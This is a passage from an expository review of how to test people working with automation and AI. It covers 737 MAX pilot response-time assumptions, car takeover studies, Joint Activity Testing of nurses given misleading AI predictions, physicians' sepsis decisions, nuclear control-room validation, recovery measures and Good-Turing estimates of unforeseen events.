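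GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from an association of aircraft manufacturers, recounts the regulators' finding that companies seemed to have turned this delay into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But the test pilots had built the delay into the test rather than measured it. A test of this kind can show that an aircraft is still controllable after four seconds, but not how many pilots would take longer to respond.

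The assumption made the MCAS hazard look small. Bellamy (2019) quotes the regulators' account of the reasoning. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only a little over 1 degree in four seconds, which a pilot should easily overcome. At the same rate, the nine-second movement on the Ethiopian flight would be about 2.4 degrees.

The regulators found no studies that supported the FAA's figures and several that contradicted them. In FAA research, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The airline pilots Casner studied also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* reports that the regulators also warned that "automation can mask some failures".

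Test pilots can also respond slowly. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, reported a ten-second MCAS scenario that involved a Boeing test pilot and had a result described as "catastrophic".

Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an unfinished FAA review, which found that Boeing had complied with all the certification requirements but implied that both Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. If so, the requirements needed to change as well as the aircraft.

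Replacing four seconds with ten would not be enough, because recognition time varies too much between failures. A loud engine failure may take two seconds to recognise, and a slowly drifting sensor may take ten minutes. GAMA accepts that companies may start from a standard figure, but recommends that they check it for each failure by testing representative pilots in realistic conditions where the failure surprises them. Companies would then need to design for the slow responses found in those tests, since many pilots respond more slowly than average.

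### What the rules require now

Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, which Congress enacted in December 2020, the FAA may not approve a new or amended design for an airliner with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and take scientific consensus into account.

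However, this requirement applies only from the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review. The edition of the code published in April 2026 sets no deadline for those regulations. The law doesn't specify a response time or a maximum miss rate, so much will depend on what the FAA accepts as realistic.

Under a separate requirement in force since 27 December 2022, new airliner designs must have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs submitted for approval before 27 December 2020 are exempt. The 737 MAX has its own timetable, which starts when the FAA certifies the largest version, the 737-10. Newly built 737 MAXs will need approved safety enhancements one year after that certification, and all those in operation will need them three years after it.

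Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA must also involve airline pilots of varying experience, from American and foreign airlines, in the evaluations that help set training for new airliners. This makes the participants more like the people who will fly the aircraft, but it doesn't ensure that the failures surprise them.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives companies sensible but voluntary advice on testing how crews use the cockpit. It recommends using three to five crews, in line with European guidance. It also recommends excluding pilots who helped write the scenarios and avoiding training that emphasises a particular alert so much that crews expect it.

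Testing three to five crews is enough to find common problems. If a design confuses half of all crews, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five crews will have trouble. But the same test is a poor way to show that problems are rare. If all five crews notice a failure, the upper limit on the miss rate is still 45%, and with three crews it is 63%. If the true miss rate were 23%, the figure for merely unexpected events in the simulator studies, all three crews would still notice the failure almost half the time. A company would have to test far more crews to show that they rarely miss a failure, or else design the aircraft so that a miss does little harm.

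### Taking over from an automated car

Drivers have much less time to respond than most pilots, and researchers have measured drivers' responses in far more experiments. Most of these experiments involve cars in which the driver can look away from the road but may have to take over when the car signals. Takeover time usually runs from that signal until the driver first steers or brakes.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for different conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device. Much of the variation therefore came from the design of the test, so a carmaker can't assume the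 average applies to its own system.

A more recent review by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments and looked at the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Drivers' other activities made takeovers worse, especially activities such as reading that make demands similar to those of driving. The review found only weak evidence that drivers did worse when they had less time, and no clear benefit from the extra information that some cars gave them during the takeover.

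Operators who respond faster can respond worse, so takeover time alone can be a misleading measure of performance. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers received a request to take over either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when it signals the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry. One driver swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror and hits a car in the next lane. Another looks around first and brakes after 3.5 seconds, when the lorry is 105 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres, so the car stops with 30 metres to spare. The second driver avoids a crash despite taking more than twice as long to respond.

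The second driver could have waited up to 4.5 seconds. With a five-second warning, the limit would be 2.5 seconds, and a driver who braked after the average 2.7 seconds would hit the lorry at about 19 mph. Evaluators should therefore compare each takeover time with the time available, and also record whether the driver checked for traffic, stayed in the lane and kept a safe distance. They should measure the time until the driver does something that helps, because a driver who grabs the wheel within a second may still not know why the car issued the warning.

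Takeover times also leave out the hardest kind of failure, because the car's request alerts the driver to the problem. In many partly automated cars, the driver has to watch the road and may have to spot a mistake without any warning. The car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe gave its operator no request to take over, and average times from experiments with a clear request would not have predicted how late the operator responded.

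## Measuring joint performance as cases get harder and advice gets worse

Joint Activity Testing measures how well people and a machine perform together as cases get harder and the machine's predictions get worse. It covers conditions that a comparison of working and failed automation leaves out, such as predictions that are only slightly off. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University have developed it since 2020. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo say they have used it in several health care and intelligence analysis projects.

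### From test cases to a curve

The testers first choose cases ranging from easy to very hard and rank them by a challenge score. The score might count how many of a patient's readings conflict, or measure how far the machine's advice is from the truth. It shouldn't be based on how well participants do with the machine, because the curve would then slope downwards whatever the machine was like.

Participants then work through the cases, some with the machine and some without. Nobody should see the same case both ways, since they might remember it. The testers then plot average performance against the challenge score, with one curve for people alone and one for each version of the machine. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs and describes a system as brittle if its performance collapses in critical scenarios.

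Here is an invented test of two systems, with the same number of cases at each level. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| Challenge level | People alone | With system A | With system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| 4 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| 5 (hardest) | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Both systems raise the average from 70% to 80%. System A adds 10 points at every level. System B adds more at the first four levels, but at level 5 people do half as well with it as without it. A test that stopped at level 4 would have shown B ahead, 92.5% to 82.5%.

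The curves are also more useful than the averages for deciding what to do next. If staff can recognise level 5 cases in advance, the designers could switch off B's advice for those cases and keep its benefits elsewhere. Otherwise, A may be the safer choice.

The curve for people alone matters because joint performance can fall as cases get harder even when the machine does no harm. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with AI advice. When the advice was misleading, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across six conditions. People did much worse on complex trips, but they had also done worse on those trips before they saw any advice. After Liu adjusted for this, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.12). Misleading advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage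 points on average.

### The nurse experiment

The largest Joint Activity Test so far is probably an experiment that Morey, Rayo and David Woods published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care as if they were monitoring the patients remotely. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they always saw a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

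- the display alone
- the display and an AI prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- the display with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the display with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't. The measure of challenge was how misleading the AI's prediction was for each patient. For example, a predicted risk of 5% is very misleading for a patient about to collapse but very accurate for one who stays stable.

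In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would be a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction. A 100% deterioration would be a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, enough to lower an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 4, the average for non-emergency patients. A figure above 100% means that the AI shifted participants' ratings by more than the gap between the two groups without AI.

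Adding annotations to the prediction had no significant effect. On their own, annotations helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but to a smaller extent. This is disappointing because the highlighted data sometimes didn't support the prediction, which might have alerted participants to a mistake. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Making the prediction less prominent might therefore reduce its harm, and perhaps its benefit too.

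*AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Why the strengths of nurses and AI did not combine

Neither the participants nor the algorithm was better in every case. The algorithm had trouble with some patients whom participants assessed easily without it, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients, they consistently got the assessment wrong.

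A formula from Berger and colleagues helps to explain this. It applies when a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then either keeps or changes their answer:

joint accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − w) + (1 − p)qr

The person's accuracy working alone is p, and the AI's accuracy is q. r is the chance that the person accepts the AI's advice when the person is wrong and the AI is right, and w is the chance that they accept it when the person is right and the AI is wrong. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, the person rejects wrong advice, and the person accepts a correction.

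If people can't distinguish good advice from bad, r and w are equal, and the formula reduces to (1 − r)p + rq. This is a weighted average of the accuracies p and q, so on any kind of case, the pair can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. The invented figures below show the effect for two equally common kinds of patient.

| | Nurse alone | AI alone | Together, if nurse accepts 70% of all advice | Together, if nurse accepts 90% of right and 30% of wrong advice |
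|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 90% | 50% | 62% | 81% |
| Subtle cases | 50% | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% |

In the third column of figures, the nurse's losses on routine cases exactly cancel their gains on subtle ones. The nurse and the AI still have different strengths, but the nurse doesn't know when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own judgment. The formula is a simplification, since it assumes that the nurse and the AI make mistakes independently within each kind of case, and the participants in the experiment gave ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

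The researchers' explanation is similar. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. They argue that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If so, telling nurses to try harder would do little good. Asking nurses to rate each patient before seeing the prediction would help test this, because it would show what they thought without it.

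Some human-machine teams do outperform both the human and the machine working alone. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) describes a 2019 study in which chemists correctly predicted the properties of compounds about 66% of the time, a machine about 72%, and the two together about 76%. The chemists used their intuition to guide which data the machine collected. Guiding data collection may be a better use of human judgement than deciding whether to believe a finished prediction, but a gain of four percentage points over the machine alone in one study is limited evidence.

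### Ratings, students and ten patients

The experiment measured how concerned nurses were about patients, not how they would treat them. If a nurse visits every patient rated 5 or higher, a drop from 9 to 6 makes no difference, but a drop from 6 to 4 means the patient isn't visited, which could be fatal. On a real ward, a nurse could also examine the patient or ask a colleague, and an alarm might sound later. The experiment therefore shows that misleading predictions distort nurses' judgement, but not how many patients would be harmed. Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues say in *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies* that evaluations should be naturalistic, and reading old cases on a screen is a compromise by that standard.

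About 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. Rayo replies that nursing students are a target population for these tools, and that 462 participants give high confidence in the results, since most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30. The analysis also accounted for differences in clinical experience. But the large sample mainly makes the result precise for students, and twelve nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people.

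The researchers say other studies have found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists did, but still got most of those cases wrong.

The small number of patients may be a bigger problem than the large number of students. If every participant rated all ten cases, the experiment collected 4,620 ratings, but of only ten patients. The figures for the most correct and most misleading predictions must depend on a few of those patients. If one of them had an unusually confusing chart, adding a thousand participants would only give a more precise estimate of that chart's effect. Repeating the experiment with different patients would be more informative than adding students.

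The experiment also doesn't show whether the AI would do more good than harm on a ward, because the researchers did not choose the cases to match how often it is misleading in practice. Suppose every prediction were as good or as bad as the extremes in the experiment, with effects at the middle of each range: a 60% gain or a 108% loss. The AI would then improve ratings on average if fewer than 60 / (60 + 108), or about 36%, of its predictions were misleading. Many real tools would easily meet that standard. But if each point lost to misleading predictions did ten times as much harm as each point gained from good ones prevented, the limit would fall to about 5%.

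Morey, Rayo and Woods would probably object to any averaging across cases, because an average can hide rare disasters. They want organisations to look separately at cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists this as one of their two minimum requirements for using AI in safety-critical work, along with testing people and AI together. This is a good answer to the complaint that their cases were unrepresentative, since a test of how people cope with bad advice needs many examples of it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would still need another source for how often such cases occur.

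### When an AI gets worse during use

In the nurse experiment, the quality of the advice varied from patient to patient. An AI can also get worse after its users have learned to rely on it, for example because of a faulty update.

Liu tested the effect of worsening advice in a chess experiment with 100 participants and thirty trials. For one group, the AI gave good advice 80% of the time in the first twenty trials and 20% of the time in the last ten. In the ten trials before the change, this group's final moves were good 70% of the time. That fell to 21% in the next five trials, about as often as the AI was right, and rose to 33% in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop, so the decline came from the advice rather than from harder chess positions.

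Liu summarises the loss by dividing performance in each period after the change by performance before it, and averaging the results:

(0.208 / 0.696 + 0.328 / 0.696) / 2 = 0.385

Participants therefore kept 38.5% of their earlier performance on average (Liu would have counted any period of better performance than before as 100%). The number combines how far performance fell with how long it stayed down, so a brief collapse and a longer, milder decline can produce the same result. It also depends on the length of the test, because a longer one would have given participants more time to adapt. Only 4 of the 48 people with a high enough starting score had returned to 90% of that score by the end.

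Liu also reanalysed two experiments. In each, five of the 24 cases had misleading advice. When judging art, 244 people without professional training were right on 51% of those five cases before they saw the advice and 34% afterwards. In dermatology, the accuracy of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field fell from 51% to 44%. Expertise may have limited the drop, but the two tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

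In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Bad advice never hurts someone who ignores the AI completely, but they also gain nothing from good advice. A design that makes the curve flatter is therefore an improvement only if people still benefit from the AI when it is right.

Improving people's knowledge of their own ability may not be enough to make them more accurate when advice is misleading. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately. But it changed their accuracy under misleading advice by only −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

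All of these are reanalyses of existing data that Liu had looked at while developing the measures. They support the general finding that bad advice makes people perform worse, but they aren't replications of the nurse experiment.

### Doctors who improved on poor advice

Bad advice did much less damage in an experiment with specialists choosing treatments. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's advice.

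The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of AI advice and withheld the advice for one case. The table shows how often physicians picked an option with the top expert rating and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice | Best option chosen | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
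| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself (31.8%), so they weren't simply copying the AI. Comparing them with the 47.1% baseline tests whether the AI helped or harmed them. They did better than this baseline too, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

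They seem to have done this by adjusting the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but change the drugs. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose a neighbouring option less often than they did without AI. When it was poor, they did so more often (39% compared with 26%), although this increase was not significant on its own (p = 0.09). With poor recommendations, neighbouring options were far more likely than distant ones to be among the best. A few physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

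This conflicts only partly with the nurse experiment. With AI, the physicians chose the exact treatment it recommended 19 percentage points more often than without it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. In that respect, they were also bad at recognising wrong advice. But a doctor can change parts of a treatment plan separately, whereas a single risk percentage gives a nurse little to adjust. The physicians were also specialists, and the 56.3% is an average over good and poor advice, not just the most misleading advice. Because every case the physicians saw was complex, their experiment covers only one end of a challenge curve and can't show its slope.

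### What the curve can predict

Morey and Rayo designed Joint Activity Testing partly to help predict how people and machines will handle untested cases. If performance falls steadily from level 2 to level 4, testers can reasonably expect performance on a new level 3 case to fall in between. Predictions beyond the hardest tested case are much riskier. In the invented example, a straight line through the first four levels predicts 70% for system A at level 5, which is exactly right. For system B it predicts 85%, but the true figure is 30%.

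Even predictions within the tested range require a challenge score that orders the cases correctly. Sivaraman and colleagues' work on sepsis shows how much the choice of score can matter. Before their experiment with physicians, they used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate whether the AI chose better treatments than the original doctors had. On a scale that combined patients' survival with changes in how ill they were, the AI's estimated score was 2.97 points higher overall.

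Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the AI was about 3 points behind, significantly worse than for other patients. But among patients with a high organ failure score, the usual measure of severity, it was 2.4 points ahead, almost the same as overall. Whether the AI appears to hold up well in difficult cases therefore depends on whether the tester's challenge score measures severity or counts abnormal organ systems.

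*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) grouped cases by how rare the disease was, which is another possible way to score difficulty. With the AI's help, physicians in the study corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses and occasionally gave up correct ones. Rarity is easy to look up once the diagnosis is known, but a rare disease with an unmistakable rash may be easier to diagnose than a common one with vague symptoms.

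One way to check a difficulty score is to see whether people working alone do worse as it rises. This is useful but incomplete, because cases that are hard for a machine may be easy for a person, as the nurse experiment showed. If a score put system B's worst cases at level 2, the system's curve would dip there and then recover, and a tester might dismiss the dip as a fluke.

The score in the nurse experiment avoids this problem by measuring directly how misleading the AI was, but nobody can calculate it until the patient's outcome is known. Researchers can therefore use the curve to estimate how bad a nurse's judgement will probably be when a prediction is wrong by a given amount, but they can't use it to warn a nurse that a current prediction is wrong. A score based on the patient's readings would be available in time to give a warning, but it might order the cases less accurately.

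Testers can check how well a curve predicts by fitting it to some of the cases and comparing its predictions with the results for the rest. Leaving the hardest cases out of the fit would best test how well the curve extrapolates. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that methods for evaluating how human-AI teams cope at the limits of an AI's competence were promising but needed more development and validation. Even a well-validated curve covers only the kinds of difficulty that testers thought to include in the scale.

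## Testing for situations nobody foresaw

Somebody has to think of a scenario before anyone can test it, although testers can still surprise the operators by not telling them what will happen. To learn how operators would handle an unforeseen situation, testers therefore have to use a substitute that they foresaw. The result is useful only if operators handle the substitute roughly as they would handle an unforeseen situation.

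Some situations that surprise people were known to somebody beforehand. Engineers design critical systems to withstand specified worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides threats beyond those events into ones that people knew about but dismissed or ignored, and true unknowns. The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was a known threat. It was about 14 metres high, and the plant had prepared for about 6. The owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Testers can cover such threats by not dropping a scenario just because somebody has rated it very unlikely.

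For true unknowns, testers have to rely on proxies, each of which makes an assumption.

| Proxy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A broad sample of known scenarios | New situations make similar demands to those in the sample |
| Several known failures at once | New situations mostly consist of familiar parts failing in unfamiliar combinations |
| Scenarios that outsiders write and keep from the designers | Outsiders don't share the designers' blind spots |
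| Failures that no procedure covers | People who improvise well in one situation improvise well in others |
| Records of surprises in real use | The future will resemble the period on record |

Machine learning researchers have done little of this testing. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) uses "resilience" to mean performing or recovering under unexpected conditions, rather than coping with slight departures from expected ones. It calls resilience "largely unaddressed" in the field's evaluations.

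### Sampling scenarios for a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives detailed guidance on choosing a broad sample of scenarios in NUREG-0711, which its staff use to review companies' applications for new or modified control rooms. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to the third revision, from 2012, in guidelines published in January 2026.

The company has to run an integrated system validation, in which crews operate a simulator of the complete control room, with its real displays, procedures and automation. The scenarios should vary along three dimensions.

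| Dimension | What the sample should include |
|---|---|
| Plant conditions | Start-up and shutdown, failed sensors and displays, accidents such as a broken steam line, and some serious events beyond those the plant was designed for |
| Operators' tasks | Monitoring automatic systems, taking manual control, following procedures, and diagnosing problems that procedures don't fully cover |
| Situational factors | High workload, a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period, fatigue, noise and poor lighting |

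One scenario can combine several of these. For example, after an uneventful hour, a crew with minimum staffing might lose some of its displays during a power failure. But no company can test more than a small share of the combinations. Suppose a company lists 20 plant events, 8 equipment faults, 5 situational factors and 3 staffing levels. Taking one of each gives 2,400 combinations, and a test with 12 scenarios covers 0.5% of them. Even pairing every event with every fault, ignoring the other factors, would take 160 scenarios.

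Companies therefore have to use judgement, and the NRC tries to stop them from choosing easy scenarios. It warns against relying too heavily on "textbook" accidents and on scenarios that are likely to end well or are simple to run on a simulator. It also wants some scenarios designed to make operators commit errors, to see whether they can recover.

The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, so they should be licensed operators instead of engineers or trainers. The company should not use members of its design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews it knows to be good. It trains the participants until their performance stops improving, but does not train them on the test scenarios. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in varying order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random because there are usually so few crews that chance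 could easily give one of them most of the hard scenarios.

The measures cover the state of the plant, the operators' actions and errors, situation awareness, workload, and physical matters such as whether people can reach the controls. The company has to say in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. It also has to justify the criterion for each measure. There are four accepted bases, with invented examples here:

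- a requirement: engineers have calculated that the crew must restore cooling within 20 minutes
- a benchmark: workload is no higher than in an existing control room that the regulator accepts
- a norm: crews make no more errors than is usual across many earlier control rooms
- expert judgement: experienced instructors consider the crew's diagnosis adequate

The NRC also asks for a margin of error, because performance in a real plant may vary more than in the test. If the limit is 20 minutes and the slowest crew took 19, the design has passed, but a crew in a real plant might still exceed the limit.

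If a design fails one of the deciding measures, the company must fix the problem before the regulator will accept the design, and it generally checks the fix by the same method that revealed the problem. Passing the same scenario again would be weak evidence about unforeseen situations, because the designers have now built a solution around it. A new scenario that tests the same demand in a different form would be a better check.

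Nobody has settled how many scenarios are enough. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory lists this among the difficulties that companies mention most often, along with setting acceptance criteria, especially for what goes on in operators' minds. His discussion appears in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of a Nuclear Energy Agency workshop.

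New reactors make the choice of scenarios harder. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes designs in which operators rarely act by hand and may supervise several reactors from a distant control centre. Under rules the United States finalised in 2026, regulators can examine a design more or less deeply depending on its novelty and how much safety depends on people. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but somebody must judge in advance where people will matter. If that judgement is wrong, the interventions nobody expected may also be the least tested.

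### Combined failures, outside authors and missing procedures

The NRC gives an example of a combined failure from a pressurised water reactor, where hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils clean water around them. If a tube bursts, the crew can normally tell from radiation on the clean side. But if the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures may help the crew treat the symptoms, but they have to find the cause by reasoning from how the plant works.

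A list of 100 single failures contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testers have to choose which combinations to try. Good candidates are failures that can mask or be mistaken for each other, like the burst tube and the dead monitors, and failures that share a cause, such as the loss of one power supply. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX left out the several warnings that one faulty sensor would set off.

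Another way to choose test cases is edge-centred testing, which O'Hara suggests in the NEA proceedings. Testers look for demanding decisions where people and machine together may be weakest, and write scenarios around them. This finds faults efficiently, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in normal operation, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

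Designers tend to test for the problems they designed against, so it helps to have other people write the scenarios. Under the NRC guidance, the people who run the validation must never have been part of the design team, but they may work for the same company. Under a stricter arrangement, a separate organisation would write the scenarios, withhold them until the design is final and use each only once. Former operators and accident investigators would be good choices to write them, because they have seen systems fail in ways their designers had not expected.

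If two groups of outsiders work separately, their lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both missed. Suppose the first group lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so 10 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. The calculation assumes that the groups search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will find the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher than the estimate.

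Scenarios without a procedure come closest to a real unanticipated situation, but they are hard to score. Evaluators have no expected sequence of actions to compare with, and experts may disagree about what the crew should have done. It is easier to judge whether the crew made the plant safe and how close the plant came to damage before that.

### Measuring recovery

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model in which a system is working normally, is in error, has stopped safely or with minimal loss, or has failed with serious loss. They argue that developers of AI for critical systems should plan for recovery as well as try to prevent errors. Three measures of recovery apply to almost any kind of failure.

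Time to a safe state runs from the start of the event until the system reaches a condition in which it can remain without further action. Testers have to define that condition beforehand. For example, a robotaxi parked at the kerb is usually safe, but one stopped in a traffic lane is not. Testers can also require the condition to last for several minutes, so that a brief improvement doesn't count. As with response times, they need a separate figure for teams that never reach a safe state.

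The safety margin left is how far the system stayed from its limit at the worst moment, as a share of the normal distance:

margin left = (limit − worst value) / (limit − normal value)

Suppose a coolant normally runs at 300°C and damage begins at 350°C. If the temperature peaks at 340°C, 10/50, or 20%, of the margin remains. This measure suits unforeseen events because testers don't need to know the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity can show whether a reactor core is safe, without a detailed model of what is happening inside it. However, an unforeseen event may cause damage through something nobody measures.

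The third measure is whether the team changed its plan. Testers note when evidence first contradicted the team's diagnosis and how long the team took to act on that evidence. They also need to record whether the change was an improvement, because a team can abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

These measures can disagree, as in this invented test of two crews.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
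| Time to a safe state | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Safety margin left | 5% | 60% |
| Change of plan after contrary evidence | None | After 4 minutes |

Crew A was faster, but it stuck with a wrong diagnosis, almost reached the limit, and recovered because its actions happened to work. Crew B was slower because it stopped to reconsider, and it never came close to damage.

### An AI pilot that seemed to misunderstand

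In one experiment, 22 teams of two people flew a simulated drone with what they believed was an AI pilot. The participants, mostly young adults from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, acted as navigator and photographer. They exchanged text messages with the pilot to get the drone into position and photograph targets. The pilot was really an experimenter following a script, so the researchers could give every team the same failures.

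Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one to two weeks apart. Every mission after the first contained two kinds of failure. In a display failure, the photographer or the pilot lost information and had to get it from a teammate. In an AI failure, the pilot asked the same question repeatedly, flew on before the photographer had taken a picture, or adjusted the altitude for the wrong target. The team had limited time to work around each failure.

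The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by mission score, efficiency at the targets and number of failures overcome. They then calculated the average number of messages per minute in which team members volunteered information, such as status updates and suggestions.

| Group | No failure | Display failure | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 8 teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Middle 7 teams | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
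| Weakest 7 teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

The best teams volunteered much more information during AI failures than during display failures, while the weakest teams hardly changed. The gap between them was 0.24 messages a minute in routine flight and 0.54 during AI failures, so a test limited to routine flight would have understated the difference. The total number of messages did not differ significantly between the groups, so the best teams weren't simply more talkative. They also asked more questions during complex failures, although the researchers had expected fewer because good teams in earlier studies had asked fewer.

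Part of the link between messages and performance comes from how the groups were defined, since they were based partly on the number of failures overcome. The failures may also have caused some of the messages. For example, a pilot who keeps asking the same question will get more answers.

The experimenters had planned the failures, and the participants must have found them less surprising as the missions went on. A simulated cyber-attack in the last mission came closest to an unforeseen situation, because the teams had not faced one before. They handled it worse than the other failures. But the last mission also had more targets, so a heavier workload may explain some of the difference.

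### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Logs from real use allow an estimate of how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Analysts sort past events into kinds and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events

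Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 2,000 interventions by remote staff, and 60 kinds of intervention appear exactly once. The chance that the next intervention is of a new kind is about 60/2,000, or 3%.

We can see why this works by taking one intervention out of the log at random. There is a 3% chance that it is one of the 60 that appeared only once, in which case the other 1,999 include none of its kind. The next intervention comes from the same source and is compared with a log of 2,000 instead of 1,999, so its chance of being a new kind is almost the same.

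At 3% per intervention, the chance that at least one of the next 100 interventions is of a new kind is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 25 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the 3% estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%.

The method assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, but a move to a new city or a software update can change it. It also assumes that events are independent, which interventions during a power cut are not. If 1,000 of the 2,000 interventions came from a single power cut, counting them as one event would double the estimate to about 6%.

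The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts sort events. If they group "fallen tree" and "fallen lamp post" as "object in road", fewer kinds will appear only once. If broader categories reduced the number of kinds seen once from 60 to 10, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. If the analysts treated every intervention as unique, it would be 100%. They therefore need to set the sorting rules before they count, and use the same rules for every period they compare.

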